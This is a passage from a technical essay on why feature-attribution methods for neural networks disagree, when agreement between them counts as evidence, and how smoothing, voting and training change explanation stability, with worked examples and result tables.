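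Sarpong and Commey base the protocol on the stronger principle that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. This principle is too strong, because two methods that share all of these choices and calculate exactly may have little left to disagree about. A disagreement between methods with different choices can also be informative to someone who knows how they differ. In the GRANITE example, the full and pure effects of x₁ differ by 3, which is the size of the interaction in the model.

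### Two theorems about the limits of attribution

Better methods would not remove all of these conflicts. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, all fit a simple model g to the network f around an input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error, or loss. Let G be the set of simple models allowed, and let

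d(f, G) = the smallest possible value, over all g in G, of g's largest loss on any input.

If an explanation fits f well throughout one neighbourhood, then by the theorem its loss reaches at least d(f, G) in another. This follows because every g in G has a loss of at least d(f, G) at some point, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that point.

The earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat from x = 1 onwards, is an example. On inputs from 0 to 2, the best straight line has a maximum error of 0.25, so d(f, G) is 0.25. The gradient at x = 1.5 corresponds to the flat line g = 1, which matches the function exactly from 1 to 2 but is off by 1 at x = 0.

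The theorem means that an explanation of this kind can fit a model everywhere only if the model is simple enough to belong to G. If f is linear and G contains all linear models, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem places no limit on the fit. One method can still be the best for a particular neighbourhood, which is a reason to choose the neighbourhood before the method.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the class of possible models is moderately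 rich, a condition neural networks easily meet.

Three functions of one feature show why. Each outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2.

| Function | Slope at x = 2 | Complete attribution |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | −1 | 1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the rise in output from the baseline, which is 1 in every case. Someone who uses the attribution to decide whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output therefore can't distinguish the first function from the third. If they answer "raise" with probability p, they are right about the first function with probability p and about the third with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would without the attribution. Linearity extends this argument to models that add up many such functions.

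This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are useless for a typical trained network. It also doesn't cover the gradient, which is not complete and gives the right slope for all three functions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly for that task. In this example, running the model at x = 2.01 would be enough.

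The theorem shows that methods can agree and still fail to provide the information someone wants. Sarpong and Commey take it to show that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, but that doesn't follow, because in the example every complete method with the same baseline gives the same attribution.

### Whether two methods share a goal

Many philosophers of science accept explanatory pluralism, the view that one phenomenon can have several correct explanations. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Context determines which alternatives the question contrasts the event with and what kind of answer is relevant, so two people asking about the same event may need different answers. Alisa Bokulich defends pluralism with the example of regularly spaced ripples in sand, arguing that causal and non-causal explanations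 of the ripples are compatible and provide different insights.

Two attributions can be compatible even when their signs are opposite. Suppose a loan model's score is 2x, where x is the applicant's salary relative to the average, and one applicant has x = −1. The gradient is 2, because a higher salary would raise the score. Integrated gradients with the average salary as its baseline gives −2, because this applicant's below-average salary lowered the score. An applicant needs the gradient to know what to change, and integrated gradients to know what went wrong. A data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed regarded opposite signs for a bankruptcy as a clear disagreement, but the two explanations disagreed only if they described the same quantity.

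Schuster and Boge's same-goal condition fits this view. ER does not apply to the two salary explanations, so their difference is not a fault in either method. Pluralism still doesn't excuse errors, such as when two programs estimate Shapley values for the same value function and their results differ by more than their sampling error. At least one of the programs is then wrong, and the difference rightly counts against them under ER.

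Whether two methods share a goal depends on how broadly the goal is defined, which makes it hard to decide. If the goal is to identify which features mattered, almost all attribution methods share it, and most pairs fail ER. If the goal is to calculate a particular formula, only methods that estimate that formula share it, and ER checks how accurately they approximate it and whether they are programmed correctly. A developer could choose the definition that gives the preferred result, by saying that two methods have different goals whenever they disagree.

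A method's name is an unreliable guide to its goal. Neely and colleagues found an average tau of only 0.28 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, so the low correlation alone does not show that either one is a bad approximation. Neely and colleagues conclude only that one can't assume the methods are interchangeable.

The philosophical assumptions behind two methods also don't reliably predict whether they will agree. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) sort methods by what their inventors assumed about the existence of explanations and how people can know them. They class the gradient as logical positivist, for example, LRP as interpretive and integrated gradients as postmodern, and they warn that comparisons between such paradigms may be difficult or meaningless. But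 a common version of LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give identical numbers for a ReLU network without biases, so comparing them on that network is meaningful even though they are classed under different paradigms.

A more useful test is to state the user's question precisely enough that running the model could answer it. For the function x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂ at (2, 3), one such question is how far the output would fall if x₁ were 0. The answer is 6, which is the value occlusion gives. Integrated gradients attributes 3 to x₁, which is a wrong answer to this question but a correct share of the total under the method's own rule. If a user needs this answer and someone offers both methods to provide it, ER applies and exposes the conflict. Running the model can't settle how to divide credit fairly, so two methods can divide it differently without either being demonstrably wrong.

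Even when methods share a precise goal, there may be several correct answers, as in the earlier counterfactual example, where either of two changes would have been enough. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) found very high disagreement between methods that produce counterfactuals, driven mainly by the dataset and the type of algorithm. It also points out that someone with several counterfactuals to choose from can include or exclude particular features at will. A lender could tell a rejected applicant that a higher salary would have secured the loan, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. The explanation could be true, but the applicant would not learn that the model uses postcodes.

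## When agreement between methods is evidence

Agreement between two methods supports an explanation only if the methods would probably have disagreed if the explanation had been wrong. Methods that share an assumption may agree whether the explanation is right or wrong.

### Independent flags and copied flags

Suppose a method flags a feature with probability 0.8 if the network uses it and 0.3 if it does not. Before seeing any explanation, we think there is a 50% chance that the network uses the feature. These numbers are invented, and only known-answer tests could supply real ones. By Bayes' rule, one flag raises the probability to

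0.5 · 0.8 / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.3) = 0.73.

A second method with the same error rates now flags the feature too. The two methods are independent if, once we know whether the network uses the feature, one method's flag doesn't help predict the other's. If they are, their probabilities of flagging the feature multiply, and the probability that the network uses it rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88. If the second method always copies the first, that probability stays at 0.73. If it copies half the time and is otherwise independent, it repeats a flag with probability 0.9 when the network uses the feature and 0.65 when it does not. The probability that the network uses the feature then rises to 0.79.

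Dethier uses a general formula for such cases. The likelihood ratio of a single flag is 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. For two flags, one multiplies the two ratios and then corrects for similarity:

joint ratio = 2.67 · 2.67 · S(used) / S(unused),

where S is the probability that both methods flag the feature, divided by what it would be if they were independent.

| Second method | S(used) | S(unused) | Joint ratio | Probability |
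|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.88 |
| Copies half the time | 1.13 | 2.17 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| Always copies | 1.25 | 3.33 | 2.7 | 0.73 |

Copying raises S most for unused features, because it turns one false flag into two.

Adding more methods does not correct an error they all share. Suppose that in 10% of cases a shared error makes every method flag the feature, and that otherwise the methods err independently. Overall, each method still flags 80% of the features the network uses and 30% of those it doesn't. If every method flags the feature, the probability that the network uses it is 0.82 with two methods, 0.83 with three, 0.78 with five and 0.63 with ten. Independent methods would sometimes miss a feature that the network uses, so ten flags out of ten suggest the shared error. Nine flags and one miss would rule that error out and raise the probability above 0.99.

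### Ruling out a rival explanation

Researchers rarely know how independent two methods are. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that independence is the wrong standard anyway. The experiments on Brownian motion with pollen and with mineral dust had nearly everything in common, so a flaw in one would probably have affected the other. They differed in the one respect that could rule out a life force in the pollen. On his account, a new method adds support if it would have failed to find the result under a rival explanation that the earlier methods had not excluded. He gives five conditions:

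1. Earlier methods have found a result.
2. The favoured hypothesis H explains these findings, but so does a rival, H′.
3. H and H′ compete. Either they cannot both be true, or accepting H′ leaves nothing in the findings for H to explain.
4. Given the earlier findings, H would strongly explain the new method's finding the result, and H′ would strongly explain its failing to find it.
5. The new method finds the result.

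Schupbach measures how strongly a hypothesis h explains a finding e by

(Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | not e)) / (Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | not e)),

which runs from −1 to 1. Condition 4 requires values close to 1, and together with condition 2 this makes the new finding almost certain under H and almost impossible under H′.

Let E be the earlier findings, R the new one, and C the possibility that neither H nor H′ is true. If H and H′ exclude each other, the new finding multiplies the probability of H by approximately

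[Pr(H)Pr(E | H) + Pr(H′)Pr(E | H′) + Pr(C)Pr(E | C)] / [Pr(H)Pr(E | H) + Pr(C)Pr(E and R | C)].

The rival's term appears only in the numerator, so H gains most when the rival was plausible and explained the earlier findings well, and gains little when the rival was far-fetched. If H and H′ could both be true, ruling out H′ also removes one way for H to be true, so H may not gain. Schupbach argues that H usually gains even then, because the earlier findings support H better once H′ no longer explains them.

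### A marker on an X-ray

Schupbach does not discuss explanation methods, so the following case extends his account, again with invented numbers. A network classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a high attribution to a bright metal marker in the corner of one image. H is the hypothesis that the network relies on the marker, perhaps because a hospital with many pneumonia patients uses such markers. H′ is the hypothesis that the network does not rely on the marker and the high attribution is an artefact of the baseline. Pneumonia appears on an X-ray as bright areas in lungs that would otherwise look dark, so turning any bright patch black might lower the network's pneumonia score.

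Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.4 for H, 0.4 for H′ and 0.2 for neither, and that integrated gradients flags the marker with probability 0.9 under H or H′ and 0.3 otherwise. If it flags the marker, the probability of H rises to 0.46. The next two methods both replace the marker and measure how far the pneumonia score falls.

| Second method | Chance of a flag under H | Under H′ | Under neither | Probability of H after a flag |
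|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a black patch | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion with a patch that matches the surroundings | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.90 |

The black patch adds almost no evidence for H because it is as likely to flag the marker under H′ as under H. But if the matching patch had not flagged the marker, the probability of H would have fallen to 0.04.

Agreement between two explanations is stronger evidence when they differ in the suspected source of error. If that source is a black baseline, running integrated gradients again with a different baseline can add more support than switching to LIME with the same black fill, even though LIME is a very different algorithm.

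The plain gradient has no baseline, so H′ cannot explain a flag from it. But H does not guarantee a flag, because the gradient is zero wherever the network's response to the marker has levelled off. A miss would therefore be weak evidence. A flag would still favour H by Bayes' rule, so Schupbach's conditions are sufficient for added support but not necessary.

The matching patch also leaves a seam, and the network may be reacting to that instead. Pasting a similar patch over an area without a marker would test this.

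### Harris's two rooms

Harris accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brownian motion but argues that it fails for many groups of scientific models. A fact about the world cannot by itself explain a model's output, so the hypothesis H must be that the result is true of the world and that both models are adequate for detecting it, and not by luck. She argues that the account fails when the models make incompatible assumptions, for example about how clouds form.

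In Room A, at most one person saw the murder. Two people name the same suspect, but they cannot both be witnesses, so the probability that both saw this suspect do it is zero. Similarly, a scientist who thinks that at most one of two cloud assumptions can be adequate should assign zero probability to both being adequate.

In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. The second person's answer adds no evidence, because every hypothesis predicts that it will match the first. A scientist who is sure that the choice of cloud assumption doesn't affect the result is in the same position.

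Harris argues that a detective who does not know which room it is must face one problem or the other, but this seems too quick. The detective can give some probability to both "this is Room B and everyone saw it" and "this is Room A and the first person guessed". If there are many suspects, these hypotheses make opposite predictions about the next answer, as condition 4 requires. The account may therefore apply to scientists who are unsure whether their models' differences matter, which Harris considers very common.

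She also points out that agreement in Room A can be evidence even though Schupbach's account does not cover it. Suppose five people are in the room, exactly one of them is a truthful witness, and the others guess independently among four equally likely suspects. As one person after another names the same suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 0.25 to 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and finally 1. It rises because the witness is increasingly likely to be among those who have spoken. If there is an even chance that the room contains a witness, five matching answers raise the probability only to 0.63.

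### Instruments or idealised models

Explanation methods share features with both. Occlusion and the gradient are computed from the network itself, so the network's reliance on a marker can directly explain why they flag it. Harris's point about model outputs therefore does not apply to them. It partly applies to LIME, which replaces the network with a linear model that is usually a false description of it.

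The choice of baseline complicates this. If an occlusion score means only "the output falls by this much when a black patch covers the marker", a different score for a grey patch doesn't contradict it, because the two scores measure different things. But if each score is supposed to be *the* contribution of the marker, the two patches are competing ways to represent its absence, and perhaps only one of them is suitable, as in Room A. Agreement across many baselines then helps to the extent that the set is likely to include a suitable one.

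The philosopher Nancy Cartwright similarly argued that agreement among models deserves a different analysis from agreement among instruments, because instruments do different things, while models are often contradictory alternatives for doing the same thing. Dethier replies that the formula for joint support depends on how the models' reports correlate, not on whether their assumptions are compatible. For example, Newtonian physics and general relativity contradict each other, yet both predict many motions accurately. Two incompatible baselines can likewise both identify a feature that the network uses. However, the formula does not give the correlation between their errors, which is usually unknown.

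Dethier also distinguishes the benefit of varying a test from the benefit of repeating it. Repetition reduces random error but does not remove any bias in the instrument. For LIME, drawing more samples therefore makes the attribution steadier but does not correct errors caused by the black fill.

Explanation methods are easier to vary one part at a time than climate models. Ryan O'Loughlin, whose objection Harris discusses, argued that climate models differ in too many ways at once for their agreement to rule out any particular rival. With a neural network, a researcher can easily change the baseline and keep everything else fixed. Comparing SHAP with LIME usually doesn't isolate a single change in this way, because the methods can differ in their baseline, sampling and weighting at the same time.

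### Methods that are bound to agree

Schuster and Boge argue for explanatory robustness on the premise that SHAP, LIME and saliency maps appear to have different sources of error. But some pairs of methods provably share sources of error. Their agreement is not evidence that their answer is right, because they would give the same answer even if it were wrong.

Ancona and colleagues, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that several methods pass credit backwards through the same weights and differ only in the factor they apply at each nonlinear unit. If a unit receives z and outputs g(z), gradient times input uses the slope g′(z), while a common version of LRP uses the ratio g(z)/z. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the two methods match on ReLU networks, even those with biases. They differ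 for a sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. At z = 4, the slope is 0.018 and the ratio is 0.246.

DeepLIFT uses the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. This is the same ratio that LRP uses if the baseline is zero, there are no biases, and the nonlinear units output 0 when they receive 0. ReLUs meet the last condition, but sigmoids do not. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also shows that LRP and gradient times input are equivalent, using a different derivation.

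Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods they compared, including integrated gradients and occlusion, give the same result on a linear model with a zero baseline. They saw the same effect on a shallow network trained on film reviews, which behaved almost linearly. If these methods agree on an unfamiliar network, it may be because the network is nearly linear between the baseline and the input. Their agreement does not show that the baseline was a good choice.

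Equivalences also cross the usual boundary between gradient methods and methods that query the model on altered inputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input, with C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws its altered inputs from a normal distribution around the original, weighs them all equally and fits a linear model with no penalty for complexity. If both methods use the same distribution, with covariance matrix Σ, then both have the expected attribution

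Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a)),

where a is a random altered input. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the slope is 3. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give 3.75 on average. Someone who wanted the slope at x = 1 would get the same wrong answer from both. When they disagree, the cause is too few samples, so comparing them tests only whether each has drawn enough. The theorem does not cover ordinary LIME, which may sort features into bins, weigh inputs by distance and drop all but a few features.

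Methods that aren't equivalent can also give the same attributions on one function. On the earlier function x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂ at (2, 3), five methods gave only two different attributions. If x₁ in the first term is squared, most of the methods give different attributions from one another.

| Method | x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂ | x₁²x₂ + 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (6, 7.5) | (24, 13.5) |
| Occlusion | (6, 7.5) | (12, 13.5) |
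| Integrated gradients | (3, 4.5) | (8, 5.5) |
| Shapley values | (3, 4.5) | (6, 7.5) |
| LIME, equal weights | (3, 4.5) | (6, 7.5) |

All five methods ranked x₂ first on the original function, but on the new one, gradient times input and integrated gradients rank x₁ first. Their earlier agreement with the other methods depended on the shape of the function. Shapley values and equal-weight LIME still match. They always do for two features, because both measure a feature's effect with the other feature off and with it on, then average the two. With three features they can differ. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), Shapley values give each feature 1/3 and LIME gives each 1/4.

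### Suppressor variables

Methods that are not equivalent can still make the same mistake. Suppose a camera measures the brightness of a patch of skin, x₁, which depends on a disease and on the lighting. It also measures the brightness of a grey card beside the skin, x₂, which depends only on the lighting. The card carries no information about the disease, but a model can use it to correct for the lighting. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

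Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the simplest version. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, η is noise, and the features are

x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η.

A classifier given only x₂ does no better than guessing, because x₂ is independent of y. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly. For y = 1 and η = 0.5, the input is (1.5, 0.5). The attributions in the table use a zero baseline and, for methods that require a noise distribution, a standard normal distribution.

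| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values, marginal | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Only the activation pattern, which is the covariance between each feature and the model's output, assigns the suppressor zero importance. Wilming and colleagues derived similar results for a more general problem with correlated noise. LIME, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations also assigned importance to the suppressor. The formula Wilming and colleagues printed for integrated gradients is wrong for a linear model, but the correct formula, weight times distance from the baseline, leads to the same conclusion. In one of their settings, the best classifier's weights are 0.703 for the informative feature and −0.711 for the suppressor,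 so ranking the features by absolute weight puts the suppressor first.

Deletion tests of faithfulness, such as pixel flipping, would not expose the problem. Without x₂, the model outputs y + η instead of y, so its predictions get worse and the test confirms that x₂ is important.

Whether this is an error depends on what someone concludes from the attribution. As a description of the model, (1.5, −0.5) is correct, because the model subtracts x₂. It would be wrong to conclude that x₂ is a sign of the disease, but every method in the table except the activation pattern could lead a reader to that conclusion. The activation pattern has the opposite weakness, because it gives x₂ zero even though a dirty card would change the diagnosis.

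In Schupbach's terms, H is the hypothesis that x₂ is associated with the disease, and H′ is the hypothesis that it only cancels noise. If H′ is true, the gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME will all still flag x₂, so their agreement cannot rule out H′. The correlation between x₂ and the label can distinguish H from H′, and computing it doesn't require an explanation method. This check works here because x₂ has no association with the label. Real suppressors may be weakly associated with the label, which makes it less clear how much importance they should receive.

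*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same failure in simulations with LIME, SHAP, LRP and Anchors, which returns rules instead of numbers. It also notes that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that counterfactual explanations may, as a result, recommend changing a suppressor, such as darkening the grey card, which would change the prediction but not the patient's skin.

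### Validating one method by another

The online catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists 19 studies that compare explanation methods with one another. Some treat SHAP or occlusion as a reference that a new method should match. Others take high agreement among several methods as a sign that the methods have converged on a reliable explanation. According to DFKI, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) warns that validating one method by another may pass on shared biases or assumptions, and so gives limited evidence of correctness.

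Shapley-based methods can agree and still share a fault. KernelSHAP, Shapley sampling values and one version of TreeSHAP all fill in missing features without regard to the known ones. Suppose a dataset has a third feature that is always the product of the first two. To explain the prediction for (2, 3, 6), these methods may run the model on (2, 3, 1), an input that can never occur. The model has learned little about such inputs, but its outputs for them still affect the attributions.

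Conditional Shapley values are meant to avoid impossible inputs, but they can change when a feature is duplicated, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Take f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the two features are independent and each averages zero. Each feature gets a conditional Shapley value of 1/2. If someone records x₂ twice under different names, x₁ gets 2/3 and each copy of x₂ gets 1/6. Another program that computes conditional Shapley values would give the same numbers, so agreement between the two programs would not reveal the problem.

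Someone can also deliberately exploit an assumption that two methods share. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally in realistic cases but behave differently on the unusual inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair. A second method that queries the model on similar inputs would probably produce fair-looking explanations too, and an auditor who compared the two would be reassured by their agreement. It would be better to compare the model's decisions for real applicants who differ mainly in the protected attribute, because this check does not use those unusual inputs.

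## Making explanations stable or consistent by design

Developers can make explanations more stable or consistent by averaging or combining them, by training a network so that one method gives stable explanations, or by training it so that different methods agree. These techniques often improve the scores they target, but they do not always make the explanations more faithful.

### Averaging over noisy copies

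Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled, with scattered pixels highlighted for no visible reason. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient at a single pixel could fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. They proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + eᵢ),

where each eᵢ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They suggested setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye.

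The earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) shows the effect. Its gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). With σ = 0.1, noisy copies of each input fall on both sides of the kink, so the average gradients are about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). The explanation therefore moves 5.6 times as far as the input, compared with 100 times without averaging. These figures assume unlimited copies; with 50 copies, two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.14, which is more than the 0.08 between the two averages.

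*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that the upper limit on how fast a SmoothGrad explanation can change is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, so more noise gives a stronger guarantee of stability. But a stable explanation can still be wrong. A map that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable, and averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. Kindermans and colleagues found that gradient times input still failed their constant-shift test after smoothing.

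SmoothGrad can hide a real, sharp change because it computes the gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noise added to the input. Suppose a credit score rises by 0.5 per unit of x, except between x = 1 and x = 1.02, where it rises by 10.5 per unit. For an applicant at x = 1.01, the gradient is 10.5, but SmoothGrad gives 0.9 when the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.2.

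| Increase in x | Actual change in score | Gradient predicts | SmoothGrad predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.18 |

SmoothGrad misses the threshold that matters most to this applicant, but it predicts the effect of a larger change much better. Yeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern on handwritten digits. As they increased the smoothing, infidelity first fell and then rose, while sensitivity kept falling. Someone who chose the amount of smoothing by stability alone would therefore choose too much.

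Theory supports this trade-off. *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proved that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) found that stronger smoothing makes saliency maps depend less on the particular training sample but moves them further from the original gradient.

How much this matters depends on whether the speckle is noise. Smilkov and colleagues admitted that it might faithfully describe the network, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls the question uncertain. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue that much of the speckle is real, because fine detail in the map reflects sharp changes in the network's function. They measure an "explanation gap", the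 difference in average spatial frequency between the maps of the original and the smoothed function. A large gap is a sign that the smoothed map may be unfaithful to the original network, but a small gap does not prove that it is faithful, since even a map and its mirror image have the same frequencies.

### Combining methods by voting

Another way to change the explanation is to merge the results of several methods. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) used ten attribution methods to rank image patches of 14 by 14 pixels and combined the results by simple averaging and by four voting rules.

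| Rule | How it merges the rankings |
|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives each patch points for its position in each ranking and adds them up |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | Adds up 1/(c + position) over the rankings, where c is a constant, often 60 |
| Kemeny–Young | Chooses the order that conflicts with the rankings on the fewest pairs |
| Schulze | Compares patches in pairs and resolves cycles by the strongest chain of majorities |

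The rules can rank different patches first. Suppose three methods rank the patches A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Kemeny–Young and Schulze put A first, because three of the five methods prefer it to B. Borda gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, so B wins with seven points to A's six. Reciprocal rank fusion also puts B first. If the three methods that prefer A share an error, the majority for A comes from counting that error three times. The ten methods in the study include closely related ones, such as DeepLIFT and a SHAP variant based on it.

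The theoretical guarantees for these voting rules assume that the rankings are independent and that a ranking π becomes less likely the further it is from the correct one, π*:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ · d(π, π*)),

where d is a distance between rankings and γ sets how quickly the probability falls. Nobody knows π*, so Xu and colleagues substituted the combined ranking. They then selected the smallest group of top explanations whose distances from it fitted this formula.

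They tested the result by replacing the 20 highest-ranked patches with the dataset's average value. The table shows their fidelity score for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where lower is better. The best single method scored 0.34, and simple averaging scored 0.37.

| Rule | All ten methods | Selected methods |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 |
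| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Voting therefore beat the best single method only after the selection. On another score, based on how often masking changed the predicted class, the best single method (0.34) beat every combination (0.37 or worse). On images of skin lesions, voting with selection did best on both scores.

The published comparison doesn't include simple averaging of the selected methods, so some of the gain may come from dropping poor explanations rather than from the voting rules. The selection also can't detect a shared error, since methods that make the same mistake will be close to a wrong consensus. Xu and colleagues tested independence by training separate models on separate data, which made no meaningful difference. But separate training only makes the models more independent, and the explanation methods can still share a baseline.

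### Training a network to have stable gradients

Instead of smoothing the explanation, a developer can smooth the network. The gradient changes quickly where the network's function is strongly curved, so Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, added a penalty on curvature to the training loss:

L = L₀ + ζ Σ ‖H(x)‖²,

where L₀ is the usual loss, H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives at training input x, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing H exactly takes one backward pass per input feature, or 3,072 for a CIFAR10 image. They avoided this by drawing a random vector v with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, because the average of ‖Hv‖² equals ‖H‖². They also used weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and replaced ReLU with the smoother softplus.

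The table shows the average correlation between explanations of CIFAR10 images before and after they added slight random noise.

| Method | Original network | Smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Every method became more stable, but a strong penalty reduced the network's accuracy. Penalties of this kind are also slow. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, got a similar effect by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

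A loss with one parameter θ shows why this works. If the loss is aθ²/2, its curvature is a, and each step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa, so training converges only if a is below 2/η. That limit is 400 at η = 0.005 but only 4 at η = 0.5. A high learning rate therefore tends to lead training to flatter solutions.

That limits curvature with respect to the weights, but explanations depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are connected because weights and inputs multiply each other. For a single unit g(w · x), the gradient with respect to w is g′x and the gradient with respect to x is g′w, so limiting one also limits the other, provided the weights do not grow too large relative to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues extend this argument to whole networks, where it holds on average near the end of training and needs a similar assumption.

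They trained a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured sensitivity as the largest change they could find in the gradient's direction after a small change to the image. Sensitivity is 0 if the direction stays the same and about 2 if it reverses.

| Training | ResNet50 sensitivity | ResNet50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
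|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| High learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| Explicit penalty on gradients | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Smoother units swapped in after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |

The explicit penalty made training about four times slower, and a high learning rate worked about as well. The last row has the best stability and the worst accuracy. ResNet50's explanations there are perfectly stable, but its accuracy is 10%, which is no better than random guessing among ten classes.

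Results on smaller datasets were mixed. On CIFAR10, a high learning rate lowered the gradient's sensitivity for a smaller ResNet from 0.35 to 0.24 but raised DeepLIFT's from 0.06 to 0.13. On STL10, which has little training data, it only slightly lowered the gradient's sensitivity for a small transformer (0.69 to 0.65) and made Grad-CAM less stable (0.38 to 0.53).

### Why attention maps can become less stable

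Some explanations of transformers use attention weights instead of gradients. A softmax makes these weights add up to 1, so their stability depends on how evenly they are spread. With four patches, moving all the attention from one patch to another changes the weights by a distance of 1.41. If each weight must stay close to 0.25, for example between 0.24 and 0.28, the weights can change by only about 0.06. A higher learning rate lets attention concentrate on fewer patches, so the weights can change more.

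On Imagenette, the high learning rate raised the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, from 0.12 to 0.35. Mehrpanah and colleagues then replaced softmax with kernelised attention, which applies a fixed function to the quantities that determine attention and does not force the weights to sum to 1. With this design, the high learning rate instead reduced rollout's sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.17.

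This supports their claim that normalisation causes the problem, but the remedy worked with only one of the functions they tried. On STL10, rollout's sensitivity rose from 0.12 to 0.61 even with kernelised attention.

### Training a network so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, made agreement itself a training goal. Their loss compares two explanations, E₁ and E₂, of each prediction:

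L = (1 − λ) · L_task − λ · [μ · s(E₁, E₂) + (1 − μ) · p(E₁, E₂)].

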